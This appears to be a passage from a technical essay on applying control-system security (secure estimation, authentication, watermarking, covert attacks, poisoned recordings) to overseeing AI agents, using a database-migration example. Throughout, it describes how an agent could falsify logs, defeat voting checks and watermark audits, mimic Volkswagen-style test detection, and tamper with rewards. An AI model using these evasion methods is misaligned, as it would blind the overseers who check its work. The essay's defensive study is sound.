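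The later arrangement has five checks but only three sources: the log, the database and the customers. Suppose the agent falsifies the log again and half the records are missing. The record count is wrong, and the chance that all ten customers still have their records is about one in a thousand. But the five checks still vote three to two in favour of success, because three of them repeat the log. The overseer needs to give each source one vote, which makes the result two to one against.

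Even the number of sources depends on what the agent can do. If it has administrator rights on the new server, it could falsify both the log and the database's answers with a single command, leaving the customers outvoted. The test from *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks* is more useful here than a number $k$, because it starts from a list of possible attacks and the readings each could alter. For an AI system, the list would have to be organised by what a single action can reach.

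Tampering can therefore make measurements fail together even if they meet Roger and colleagues' definition, which requires that they would not all fail together by chance. Two cameras might run for years without failing at the same time, yet share a video server where one command can replace both pictures. Human judgement has the same weakness if two reviewers read the same misleading summary. If every source is false in a consistent way, more voting doesn't help. Everitt and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, even an agent with decoupled feedback can't distinguish this case from one in which nothing is corrupt.

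### One sensor out of reach

A single secure sensor can be enough if the engineers know which one it is. An estimator for the tank can ignore two gauges on the network and use a third in a locked cabinet with its own cable. The sensor still has to measure the right thing, so a secure GPS receiver would be enough for the car in the previous section but a secure speedometer would not.

Naghnaeian and colleagues extend this to an attacker who also controls the actuators. A digital controller typically sends a command, holds it for a fixed period, then sends the next. If the sensor takes one reading per command, an attacker may be able to disturb the plant between readings and bring the output back almost to its expected value in time for each one. Naghnaeian and colleagues show that if the output is sampled several times per command, and the state is observable from the one secure sensor, every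 attack that grows without limit eventually becomes visible. If no sensor is secure, they see no hope of detecting such an attacker, who can subtract from the readings exactly what the false commands add.

Sometimes engineers believe that at least one sensor is uncompromised but don't know which. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) shows that an estimator can still calculate a set of states that is certain to contain the true one, even if all but one of the sensors are compromised and the compromised ones change from one step to the next. The method requires known limits on the noise, a known set of possible starting states, and a plant that is observable from whichever sensors remain uncompromised. If only one sensor may be uncompromised, the plant must be observable from each sensor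 alone.

At each step, the estimator computes which states the plant could have reached, then finds the ones that fit each sensor's reading. If the plant is observable only from several sensors together, it finds the states that fit all the readings in each group of that size. It then keeps every state that fits at least one group.

Suppose the tank's level was close to 4 metres an hour ago, the inputs since then have cancelled out, and the gauges now read 4, 7 and 9. The estimator can discard 7 and 9, because the level can't have risen that far. To avoid this, the attacker has to change the false readings slowly. If the model's prediction may be wrong by 5 centimetres an hour, the attacker can raise the readings of two gauges by about a metre in 20 hours. The estimator can then narrow the level to near 4 or near 5 metres, but can't determine which is correct.

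Such a set is often enough for a decision. If the tank's rim is at 6 metres, the tank isn't overflowing in either case. An overseer can apply the same reasoning to an AI system by accepting a result only if every source shows success. A false success can't pass if at least one source is honest, but one broken or hostile source can block a real success. The rule also fails if a single action can reach every source.

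### Authenticating a few of the messages

If the attacker is on the network but hasn't tampered with the sensors, cryptography can protect the readings. Each sensor can compute a short tag, called a message authentication code, from its reading and a secret key it shares with the estimator. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag for a false reading.

Computing and sending these tags takes time. Jovanov and Pajic give the example of the basic network used in cars, where a packet holds only 64 bits of data. If every reading carries a tag, there may be too little time to send all the readings. They therefore ask what happens if the sensors authenticate only some of their readings, in blocks of $f$ consecutive steps that start at most $L$ steps apart.

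They prove that the error then stays bounded even if the attacker controls all the other readings and knows the schedule. It is enough for $f$ to equal the number of steps of readings needed to determine the state or the number of unstable modes, whichever is smaller. If a stealthy attacker doesn't know the schedule, authenticating one step at a time is always enough.

In the tank example, an attacker can cause a larger error if it knows when readings are authenticated. Suppose the gauges authenticate their readings once a day, at noon. The attacker can't alter the noon readings, so any accumulated error appears in full in the residual and must be below 5 centimetres to avoid an alarm. An attacker who knows the schedule can build up an error for half the day and remove it during the other half, reaching about a third of a metre with the figures used earlier. An attacker who doesn't know the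 schedule has to keep the error below 5 centimetres all the time, because the next reading might be authenticated.

To design a schedule, Jovanov and Pajic try longer and longer gaps between authenticated blocks. For each gap, they calculate the largest error a stealthy attacker could cause, and they choose the longest gap that keeps that error acceptable. In their model of a vehicle following a path, the sensors report position and speed every hundredth of a second, and the acceptable error is up to half a metre in position and half a metre per second in speed. Without authentication, an attacker who controls every sensor can exceed the combined limit in four steps. Authenticating one step in 30 prevents this, but one in 35 does not.

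In a second example, a car estimates the distance, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead, and authenticating messages at two steps in every 20 is enough. Jovanov and Pajic summarise their results as three automotive case studies with less than 10% of messages authenticated, but they work through only these two in the paper, at just over 3% and at 10%.

Khazraei and Pajic prove a similar result for secure estimators with bounded noise. It is enough to authenticate, once in every bounded interval, a group of sensors from which the state is observable. This holds if an alarm compares successive estimates, or if the plant and window length are such that the overlap between windows makes the alarm unnecessary. Without either, one false reading at one step can cause an arbitrarily large error, and that group has to authenticate its readings at every step.

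These results depend on the plant's state carrying over from one reading to the next. A correct reading at noon reveals a false one from eleven o'clock because the error in the estimate is still there. An overseer gets the same benefit from checking a database once a week, since records lost on Monday are still missing on Friday. But if an agent does 30 unrelated tasks, a careful check of one gives no direct evidence of whether the other 29 succeeded. At most, it is evidence of how the agent usually behaves, and only if the agent couldn't tell which task the overseer would check.

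### What an authenticated reading proves

A valid tag proves that a reading came from the sensor and wasn't altered on the way, but not that the sensor measured an unmanipulated scene. Jovanov and Pajic distinguish attacks over a network from attacks on a sensor's physical surroundings, such as false satellite signals sent to a GPS receiver. Their guarantee covers only the network attacks. At the waterworks, an intruder could put a bucket of water under the float, and the gauge would then correctly measure the level in the bucket and send every reading with a valid tag.

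Everitt and colleagues consider it plausible that engineers can make some states safe from sensor faults, because whether such a fault occurs depends on where the agent is when it takes the reading. But a supervisor who misjudges a situation may misjudge it wherever the agent is, so they suggest analysing such errors under different assumptions.

It is therefore unclear what would count as an authenticated reading of an AI system's success. A developer could run the tests on a separate machine that signs the results, which would stop an agent from editing the test file or forging the report. But the signature would prove only that the code passed those tests. The function that doubles its first argument instead of adding two numbers would still pass, and the signature on its result would be valid.

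The database allows a better check because the outcome consists of data that the overseer had beforehand. Before the migration, the overseer can use a secret key to compute a tag for every record, then keep the key and the tags where the agent can't reach them. Afterwards, the overseer retrieves every record, recomputes its tag and compares it with the original. Blank or altered records would fail. The tags authenticate the thing being measured as well as the message about it. However, the check would prove only that the records still exist somewhere, because the agent could answer the requests from a cached copy while the live website uses an incomplete database.

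Most outcomes aren't data that somebody could tag in advance. If the task is to write a function that works on every input, or to make a website easier to use, the overseer has no earlier copy of the correct result. The nearest equivalent to a tag is for people to investigate the result carefully themselves, using equipment the AI system can't reach. Like authenticating a message, this takes substantial resources, so overseers could do it only occasionally. The cases they investigated could form a trusted set of examples where they are confident that the measurements match the real outcome. That confidence depends on how well the investigators understand the task, because no key can verify that they checked the right thing.

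## An adversary that is the controller

In every example so far, the pump program has worked as intended. The estimator could subtract the effect of the program's commands because they were recorded correctly and the pump carried them out. Neither condition can be assumed when an AI system is suspected of tampering. The system issues the commands, may write the log that records them, and may also have altered the readings.

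### What an estimator needs from the controller

Fawzi and colleagues recover the state at the start of a window of readings, then use the plant's equations to carry it forward to the present. This second step requires knowing the inputs the plant received. If an intruder controls some of the actuators, the estimator has to recover the inputs from those actuators as well as the state. They count attacked sensors and actuators together and find that recovery requires the total to be less than half the number of sensors, since all the attacked components might be sensors.

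Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, consider an intruder who can change the messages between controller and plant in both directions. The controller orders the input $u$, but the plant receives $u + a_u$. The sensors measure $y$, but the controller receives $y + a_y$. They prove that the plant then behaves exactly as it would under some other controller with no intruder. Results about attacks on a whole control loop therefore also apply to a controller that is itself the adversary. But when the adversary is an intruder, the controller is still uncompromised and can keep information secret from the intruder.

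### A secret signal in the inputs

In a replay attack, an intruder records the gauge's readings during normal operation and plays them back while sending false commands to the pump, much as Stuxnet did at Natanz. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed such attacks in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). Satchidanandan and Kumar recount in *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) that a plant is susceptible to replay only if the matrix $(A+BL)(I-KC)$ is stable, meaning that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any vector toward zero. $L$ sets how strongly the controller responds to the estimated state, and $K$ is again the Kalman filter's correction fraction.

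When the recording starts, it doesn't match the estimator's prediction, and this matrix determines how the mismatch changes over time. For the tank, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all 1. If $L$ is −0.5 and $K$ is 0.5, the matrix is 0.25, so the mismatch shrinks by three quarters every hour. After a few hours, the residuals look just like those of the quiet day.

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy is to add a random component that nobody can predict, called a watermark or private excitation, to each command. The estimator uses the current random values to predict the level, but the recording reflects old ones, so the residuals stay larger than normal.

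Satchidanandan and Kumar consider an intruder who controls every sensor and can use any method, not just a recording. They first show what such an intruder can do when there is no secret. Let $g_t$ be the command that the control program calculates from the readings it receives. The intruder knows $g_t$, because it knows the program and supplied the readings. It can therefore report

$$z[t+1] = a\,z[t] + b\,g_t + w'[t+1],$$

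where $z$ is the reported state and $w'$ is imitation noise with the same statistics as the plant's own. The intruder is simulating an imaginary tank and doesn't even have to look at the real one. No test can expose it, because $w'$ could have been the real noise.

Now let the actuator add a secret random number $e[t]$ to each command, so that the true state follows

$$x[t+1] = a\,x[t] + b\,g_t + b\,e[t] + w[t+1].$$

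Everyone may know the variance of $e$, but only the actuator knows its values. The actuator calculates the unexplained change in the reports, $r[t+1] = z[t+1] - a z[t] - b g_t$. If the reports are honest, $r$ is just $be + w$. Writing $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for a long-run average and $\sigma^2$ for a variance, the actuator then checks two conditions:

$$\langle (r - be)^2 \rangle = \sigma_w^2 \quad \text{(noise test)}, \qquad \langle r^2 \rangle = b^2\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_w^2 \quad \text{(watermark test)}.$$

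For the tank, $a$ and $b$ are 1. Suppose the noise typically changes the level by 1 centimetre an hour and the secret signal by 2, so that the variances are 1 and 4. The tests then give these values, in square centimetres:

| What the intruder reports | Noise test (should be 1) | Watermark test (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The true level | 1 | 5 |
| A simulated tank without a secret signal | 5 | 1 |
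| A simulated tank with a random signal of its own | 9 | 5 |
| 60% of each real unexplained change | 1 | 1.8 |

Each false method fails at least one test. To prove that any other false method also fails unless it changes almost nothing, let $v = r - be - w$ be the distortion in the reports. The noise test requires $\langle v^2\rangle = -2\langle vw\rangle$. Given this, the watermark test requires $\langle ev\rangle = 0$, so the distortion can't be correlated with the secret signal.

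The intruder can calculate the sum $be + w$ from the true readings but can't separate its two parts. Its best estimate of $w$ is a fraction $\beta$ of the sum, where

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{b^2\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_w^2},$$

which is one fifth for the tank. Because the distortion can depend on $w$ only through the sum,

$$\langle vw\rangle = \beta\left(b\langle ve\rangle + \langle vw\rangle\right) = \beta\langle vw\rangle .$$

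Since $\beta$ is less than 1, $\langle vw\rangle$ must be zero, and so must $\langle v^2\rangle$. An intruder who controls every sensor can therefore pass both tests only if the distortions they add have an average square of zero.

The error in the reported state, $d = z - x$, follows $d[t+1] = a\,d[t] + v[t+1]$. If the plant damps out disturbances ($|a| < 1$), the average square of $d$ is zero as well. The tank has $a = 1$, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. An intruder who adds a constant 3 metres from the start passes both tests, because $v$ is then zero at every later step.

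The secret signal also disturbs the plant. With the figures above and simple feedback control, it would make the variance of the water level five times as large as the noise alone would. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) calculates the best trade-off between control and detection, and gives a procedure that approaches it even when the plant's parameters are initially unknown. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) instead designs the controller and the watermark together, including which inputs should carry the signal and how strongly.

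### When the adversary knows the secret

Satchidanandan and Kumar's proof requires an honest actuator. An adversary that chose $e$ can subtract it from $be + w$ and obtain $w$ exactly, so $\beta$ becomes 1 and the last equation no longer forces anything to be zero. The adversary can simulate a tank that includes the real $e$ and report the simulated readings. Both tests then give the correct values, whatever is happening in the real tank. An AI system that generates its own watermark can do the same.

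A separate party could inject the signal instead. Suppose the water company gives an auditor a small second pump and keeps its random settings secret from the main controller. The auditor would catch readings replayed from a recording or generated by a simulated tank. But a controller that can see the true readings before it falsifies them has another way to deceive the auditor.

*A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Roy Smith, 2011) describes a covert attack, in which the adversary changes the inputs and removes the effect of that change from the readings. Suppose the tank is at 4 metres and the controller logs an order to raise the level by 1 metre an hour but supplies no water, so the level stays at 4. The controller adds 1 metre to the first hourly reading, 2 to the second and 3 to the third. The display then shows 5, 6 and 7, which match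 the logged order, so every residual is zero.

The auditor's pump makes no difference:

| Hour | Change ordered | Change supplied | Auditor's secret change | True level | Reported level | Level predicted from the previous report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The controller does not need to know the auditor's settings, because the true readings already contain their effect. When the controller adds its own correction to those readings, it passes that effect on.

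Pasqualetti and colleagues prove this for every linear plant. They define an active monitor as a dynamic monitor that can also inject test signals, and they show that injecting signals doesn't reduce the set of undetectable attacks. A linear plant's readings are the sum of its response to the attack and its response to the test signal. If the readings under attack match those of some attack-free run, they still match after the test signal adds the same response to both. An adversary can therefore design such an attack without knowing the signal.

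This doesn't contradict the success of watermarking. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that replay is not a worst-case attack, since an active monitor can detect it, and their theorem concerns attacks that would leave no trace even in a plant without noise. A watermark prevents an intruder from hiding a false signal in imitation noise. It doesn't affect the covert attack or the constant 3 metres, which needs no noise to hide in.

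The covert attack is difficult to carry out. Li and colleagues show that someone who sees only the ordered inputs and the reported readings will miss an attack exactly when the false readings cancel the false inputs' entire effect on the plant's output. The adversary therefore needs an accurate model of the plant and access to every sensor that would show the difference. *Actuator Security Index for Structured Systems* (2020) measures this difficulty by the smallest number of sensors and actuators an attacker needs to misuse a given actuator without leaving a trace. For the tank's pump, the number is four, as it was for the hidden valve, so the attack is impossible if the attacker can't reach one of the gauges.

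An overseer of the database migration could try something like the auditor's pump by having another program secretly edit a few customer records while the agent works. If the agent has pointed the website at an old cached copy, the edits won't appear on the site. But if the agent serves surviving records from the new database and uses the cache only for the ones it lost, edits to surviving records will appear correctly. The overseer would then detect the loss only by happening to edit a lost record or by checking every record.

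### Malicious actuators with honest sensors

In *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems*, Das, Dey and Chatterjee (2023) make nearly the opposite assumption to Satchidanandan and Kumar. All their sensors are honest, but an attacker has taken over some actuators and can see everything that happens in the plant. They ask whether a rule, which they call a separator, could tell honest control from attacked control with certainty, given an infinitely long record of the state.

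Let $Q_n$ be the probability distribution of the first $n$ steps of the record under honest control, and $\check Q_n$ the distribution under attack. Provided that the attack doesn't rule out any record that honest control could produce, a separator exists if and only if

$$\frac{dQ_n}{d\check Q_n} \to 0$$

with probability 1 when the attack is under way. In other words, the record must eventually become infinitely less likely under honest control than under attack.

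Suppose an honest program runs the pump in a random half of all hours, and a hijacked pump runs in 60% of them. After 1,000 hours with the hijacked pump, the record is typically about 500 million times less likely under honest control than under the hijacker, and the ratio of the first probability to the second keeps falling as the hijacking continues. If the hijacker stops after ten hours, the ratio settles at some positive number, and no rule can determine with certainty from the record whether the pump was hijacked.

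For linear plants, Das and colleagues have the honest actuators add private excitation. They require that every part of the plant be influenced, directly or indirectly, by at least one honest actuator, and they explicitly exclude the case where all actuators are malicious. They say that an attacker with access to every input, the full history and a complete model can stay hidden forever. They also note that earlier watermarking methods work only if the control actions are hidden from the attacker.

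They state the exclusion without proving it, and it may underestimate what uncompromised sensors can show. If a tank is filling when it should be steady, uncompromised gauges will show the rising level, whoever controls the pumps. Li and colleagues prove that anyone who knows the control law and sees the plant's true outputs and the inputs it actually received can in principle detect any attack that changes the plant's behaviour. An overseer with enough uncompromised sensors might not need to know whether the AI system was malicious, since the sensors would show whether the records still existed.

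Still, the excluded case is the usual one in AI training, where the system under suspicion is the only actuator. Das and colleagues offer conditions for a separator to exist rather than a usable test, even in the cases they include. The conditions depend on infinitely long records and don't identify which component is malicious.

### Defences that don't trust the controller

Some engineers have designed systems assuming that a controller may be faulty or hostile. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller normally runs the plant while a simple, well-tested one stands by. A decision program monitors the plant and switches to the simple controller if the plant nears a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. At the waterworks, the complex controller might schedule pumping around electricity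 prices, while the simple one turns the pump off above 3.2 metres.

*Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Adepu, Brasser and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor for plants with many small industrial controllers. The monitor merges all the control programs into one, runs it alongside a model of the physics, and works out which states correct control could produce. It compares these with the readings and commands the controllers report. A hijacked controller may report believable readings from its own sensors, but its actions also affect what other controllers measure. In tests on a small water-treatment plant built for research, the monitor detected every attack the researchers tried and gave no false alarms at its normal thresholds.

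*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) protects a single controller with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software can't alter. The environment holds the incoming sensor data, the controller's settings and a program that checks each output against a range calculated from a model, but the controller runs outside it. In tests on a car's anti-lock brakes, the speed of detection depended on how far the false output was from the correct one.

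| Defence | What it distrusts | What it trusts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The complex controller | The sensors, the simple controller, and a region of safe states |
| Control-behaviour integrity | A few of the plant's controllers | The other controllers, an isolated monitor, and the original control programs |
| CyFence | The controller's code and output | The sensor data, the stored settings, and a model of expected behaviour |

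All three depend on readings that the hostile controller can't completely falsify, and two also need a reference for correct control. At the waterworks, that reference is easy to write down. If the level is 2.9 metres and the pump is off, something is wrong. But developers train an AI system because they can't write down what it should do in each situation. Two competent agents might migrate the same database with different commands, so a difference between them wouldn't prove that either was wrong.

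Developers could compare the agent's commands with those from their own copy of the trained model. This might reveal that an intruder had altered the agent, but it wouldn't reveal tampering that the agent had learned in training, because the copy would have learned it too. Longari and colleagues give a related reason for leaving the controller outside the protected area. Trusted components should be simple enough to verify, and a machine-learned controller would be especially hard to verify.

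Simplex requires less, because it needs only a safe fallback and a way to tell when to use it. An overseer could keep the old database running and switch back to it if too many records disappeared from the new one. But the switch depends on a correct count of the records, and the agent might be able to falsify that count.

### The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose engine software, legally termed a defeat device, behaved differently during official emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount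 of nitrogen oxides.

The engine software was the controller, and it didn't falsify any readings. The laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly, so even a perfect secure estimator would have reported low emissions, although the car emitted more on the road. Protecting the sensors can't solve this problem, because the controller changes the plant's real behaviour during measurement.

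Measurements on the road exposed the difference. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, reported the emissions of three diesel cars they had driven with portable measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount. The third car, from another manufacturer, was generally within the limit. The method worked because the equipment was independent of the car and measured emissions in conditions that the software didn't recognise as a test. Regulators could then investigate why the results differed.

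D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is Your Software on Dope?*, look for a formal definition of this kind of behaviour, which they call software doping. One of their definitions compares a program's behaviour on standard inputs, such as an official driving cycle, with its behaviour on similar ones. In a simplified form, a program $S$ is robustly clean if

$$d_{\text{in}}(i, i') \le \kappa_{\text{in}} \;\Rightarrow\; d_{\text{out}}(S(i), S(i')) \le \kappa_{\text{out}}$$

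for every standard input $i$ and every other input $i'$. The functions $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ measure how far apart two inputs or two outputs are, and the constants $\kappa$ set the limits. A car whose emissions jump when the driver departs slightly from the official cycle violates the condition.

This definition is attractive for learned systems because it compares the program with itself and so needs no reference for correct control. An overseer could give a coding agent nearly identical tasks, with and without signs that somebody will check the result, and compare its behaviour. Somebody still has to choose what counts as similar, and needs trustworthy measurements of the outcome in both cases. The comparison also can't catch consistent misbehaviour, so an agent that rewrites the test file on every task counts as robustly clean.

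### Tampering without an aim to hide

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made cars that passed an emissions test they should have failed. An optimiser could produce a similar car without anyone intending it. Suppose a program adjusts thousands of engine settings to get good fuel economy and low emissions, but measures emissions only on the official driving cycle. It might arrive at settings that produce low emissions at the speeds in the cycle and high emissions at other speeds, even though nobody wrote code to detect the test and the program was only optimising its score.

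Reward tampering can arise in the same way. Hiding the tampering raises the measured reward only if somebody looks for it and lowers the reward when they find it. A coding agent might overwrite a test file and not hide the change, because nothing in its training made hiding useful.

Much of control security assumes an attacker who wants to avoid detection. Pasqualetti and colleagues build this aim into their model, and Adepu and colleagues leave out crude attacks, such as flooding the network, which would alert the operator. This assumption makes sense for an intruder whom the operator would lock out, but it may not hold for a reward-trained system.

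The recovery theorem for a limited number of false sensors doesn't depend on what the adversary wants, and neither do Everitt and colleagues' results on corrupted rewards. The watermark tests work on a sensor that reports false values for any reason, and Satchidanandan and Kumar note that their method doesn't distinguish a hostile component from a faulty one.

Other guarantees limit how much damage an attacker can do while avoiding detection. Satchidanandan and Kumar's limit on distortion applies only while the reports pass both tests, and Jovanov and Pajic's limits on the estimation error apply only while the attacker keeps the probability of an alarm low. An adversary that ignores the alarm can cause any error it likes until somebody responds. At the waterworks, the operator can disconnect the false gauge or switch to manual control. If an AI system is deleting records, an alarm helps only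 if it comes early enough for somebody to stop the system or restore the data.

Results about undetectable attacks show what an adversary could do, but they don't predict what a trained system will do. A covert attack on the tank requires an exact correction to every reading, and a system that gains nothing from hiding has no incentive to make one. The overseer may therefore catch many cases of tampering that a worst-case theorem classes as undetectable. But if developers then penalise only the cases they catch, they may give the system an incentive to hide other tampering.

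## A plant model learned from data

Engineers can write an equation for how a water tank behaves before they collect any data from it. Nobody has a comparable equation for the servers and scripts that a coding agent works on, although an overseer may have records of thousands of earlier tasks. Control engineers have a milder version of this problem with plants too complicated to model from first principles, and some now check new readings directly against recorded data.

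### One recording instead of an equation

Suppose somebody records a tank for four hours without knowing its equation. The ordered changes in level are 1, 0, −1 and 0 metres, and the levels at the start of each hour are 2, 3, 3 and 2 metres. Cutting the recording into overlapping two-hour windows and writing each window as a column gives

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 3 & 3 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 & 2 \end{bmatrix} \quad \begin{matrix} \text{order, first hour} \\ \text{level, first hour} \\ \text{order, second hour} \\ \text{level, second hour} \end{matrix}$$

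This is a Hankel matrix, in which each column is the same recording shifted one time step from the column before. Because the tank is linear, any weighted sum of the columns is also something the tank could do.

Suppose the level is 4 metres, and the controller orders half a metre more in the first hour and nothing in the second. The only weights that reproduce these three numbers are 1.1 for the first column, 0 for the second and 0.6 for the third. The same weights give a second level of $1.1 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 2 = 4.5$ metres. The estimator predicts this level correctly without an equation, even though the level never got that high in the recording. If the gauge reads 7 instead of 4.5, no weights fit, so some of the data must be false.

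The recording has to be varied enough for this to work. Two hours of the tank's behaviour depend on three numbers, the starting level and the two orders, so the matrix needs three independent columns. If the pump had been idle throughout, all the columns would be identical, and the estimator would have no idea what the pump does. In general, for a plant with $m$ inputs and $n$ state variables, and windows of $L$ steps, the condition is

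$$\operatorname{rank} H = mL + n.$$

Engineers call an input "persistently exciting" if it varies enough. Jan Willems and colleagues proved in 2005 that such an input is sufficient for the columns to generate every possible trajectory of a controllable linear plant. The rank condition, a later refinement, is both necessary and sufficient.

### Secure estimation from recorded data

*Secure Data Reconstruction* (Yan, Markovsky and Lygeros, 2025) uses the matrix to correct false readings. Its estimator has an old recording and a new run in which up to $k$ channels may be false. A channel is all the readings from one sensor or all the logged values of one input. The estimator leaves out $k$ channels at a time and looks for weights that reproduce the others. If it finds them, it uses the same weights to fill in the channels it left out.

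They prove that this gives the true run if deleting the rows of any $2k$ channels doesn't lower the rank of the Hankel matrix. If the condition fails, an attacker can make the estimator accept a false run. The condition is sparse observability again, but the test now uses the recording instead of the matrices $A$ and $C$. For the tank with three gauges and a reliable log of the orders, the log and any one gauge determine the run, so the estimator can tolerate one false gauge, as before.

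The method can also treat the log as possibly false, which is useful if the controller writes it. The tank then narrowly fails the condition, because the last order in a window hasn't affected any gauge yet and so can't be checked. If at most one of the four channels is false, the estimator can still recover all the levels and every earlier order.

Trying every set of channels becomes slow for large plants, so Yan and colleagues also give a faster method that chooses the weights with the smallest total mismatch. This method needs stronger conditions to find the true run. For noisy data, they give only an approximate procedure, which they test in simulations.

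Recorded data can also show how exposed a plant is. The index described in the previous section counts the sensors and actuators an attacker needs to misuse a given component without leaving a trace. Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025), in *Security Index from Input/Output Data*, calculate it without a plant model. They use the fact that a traceless attack is an ordinary run of the plant with the signs of its readings reversed. An attacker who secretly raises the tank's level by a metre has to subtract from each gauge the one-metre rise it would otherwise have shown.

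The calculation therefore searches the combinations of recorded windows for a run that starts from rest, uses the component in question, involves as few other components as possible and leaves every protected sensor at zero. Shinohara and colleagues prove that the result equals the model-based index if each half of a window is at least $n$ steps long and the input is varied enough. For the tank's pump, the index would again be four, counting the pump and the three gauges. Their proof is for data without noise, and the search can take exponentially long.

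The data have to come from the real, unattacked plant. Suppose one of the tank's gauges is disconnected and always shows the same number, but somebody filled in its records by copying another gauge. The calculation would still give four, although an attacker would need only three components, the pump and the two working gauges.

If an operator only wants to detect an attack, there are two ways to use the data, and Gadginmath, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2022), in *Direct vs Indirect Methods for Behavior-based Attack Detection*, compare them. Both methods put all the inputs and readings from a run into one vector $Z$ and raise an alarm if

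$$Z^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} Z$$

is above a threshold. The covariance matrix $S$ describes how the numbers normally vary together. A falling level while the pump runs hard would get a high score, even if the level and the pump speed were both ordinary numbers on their own.

The direct method estimates every entry of $S$ from past runs. The indirect method first fits a small model of how one short stretch of a run leads to the next, then calculates $S$ from it. In simulations of a plant with three state variables, the direct method was better when there were many past runs relative to the length of a run, and the indirect method was better when there were few. With 14 steps, one input and one output, $Z$ has 28 entries, and the direct method needs more than 28 past runs to give a reasonable estimate. The indirect method can need much less data because it assumes that a small dynamical system produced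 the runs.

The simulated attack was random noise added to the input and the reading, which is much easier to detect than a covert attack. A covert attack would make $Z$ look like a normal run, so neither method would detect it, however accurate the estimate of $S$ was.

All three papers assume that the recordings are free of attacks. Gadginmath and colleagues start from attack-free experiments, and Yan and colleagues state that recovery would otherwise be impossible, because the recording represents the plant. An engineer who knows a tank's dimensions can derive its equation without old readings, but one who learns the model from data has to trust the old readings in order to judge the new ones.

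### False recordings

What if some of the recordings are false? It might seem that an engineer could clean them by the same majority vote that works for live gauges. Suppose that three gauges left these records:

| Hour | Gauge 1 | Gauge 2 | Gauge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the engineer knows that every gauge measures the level in metres, and that at most one is false, gauge 3 must be false. But an engineer who has only the records can't rule out that gauge 3 is accurate and marked in half-metres.

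Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, prove that this ambiguity is general. They assume that the inputs and some of the sensor records are in protected storage, while an attacker may have changed the others in any way. Let $C_i$ be the row of the plant's matrix that describes an unprotected sensor $i$, and let $C_j$ describe another sensor. Now imagine a second plant that is the same except that its sensor $i$ measures $C_i + \alpha C_j$ for some number $\alpha$. If an attacker subtracts $\alpha$ times the readings of sensor $j$ from those of sensor $i$, the records become

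$$(C_i + \alpha C_j)\,x - \alpha C_j\,x = C_i\,x ,$$

which are the genuine records of the first plant. The two data sets are identical, although one is honest and the other is poisoned. No program can therefore accept every honest data set and also detect every poisoned one.

Knowing that at most one channel is false doesn't help, because the records also fit an explanation in which no channel is false. Shinohara and colleagues contrast this with a known plant, where redundant sensors do allow detection. Three gauges provide useful redundancy only if somebody knows that they measure the same thing.

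They also prove that unprotected records can't improve any worst-case guarantee. Whatever an unprotected record contains, some attack could explain the difference between it and the true readings. The plants that fit all the data are therefore exactly the plants that fit the protected data alone. So nobody can certify a safety limit on an output whose records are all unprotected, because some plant that fits the data would break the limit.

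These results are about worst cases, so unprotected records may still be useful in practice. Most old records are probably genuine, and a model fitted to them may predict well, but the engineer can't prove that it will.

Shinohara and colleagues then show how a plant can recover from poisoning if its new readings haven't been tampered with. The controller starts with only the protected records and adds a small random signal to its commands. The signal makes the new data varied enough to learn from, and unlike a watermark, it doesn't need to be secret. Once it has enough data, the controller fits a rule that predicts the unprotected sensors' readings from recent commands and protected readings. It then applies this rule to the old records to calculate what the unprotected sensors should have recorded, and any difference from the recorded values is due to the attack.

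This works exactly for linear plants without noise if the state is observable from the protected sensors. In a simulation, a controller had to balance a pendulum on a moving cart, using 120 recorded samples in which the attacker had falsified the cart's speed. A standard data-driven controller became unstable in all 20 trials. A controller that ignored the speed records kept the pendulum balanced but exceeded the speed limit. The new method exceeded the speed limit slightly at first, then stayed within all the limits after repairing the records. The repair depends on trustworthy live sensors, but an overseer who suspects that an AI system is tampering now has no more reason to trust its new measurements than its old ones.

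*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can falsify a plant's recorded states so that any linear feedback controller that stabilises the plant described by the records will destabilise the real one. The attacker doesn't need a model of the plant or knowledge of how the engineers will design the controller. Testing the controller against the falsified records would not reveal the problem.

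### A tank with no honest records

If the controller has been running the covert attack from the previous section since the tank opened, the tank has stayed at 4 metres while the records have shown the ordered levels of 5, 6 and 7.

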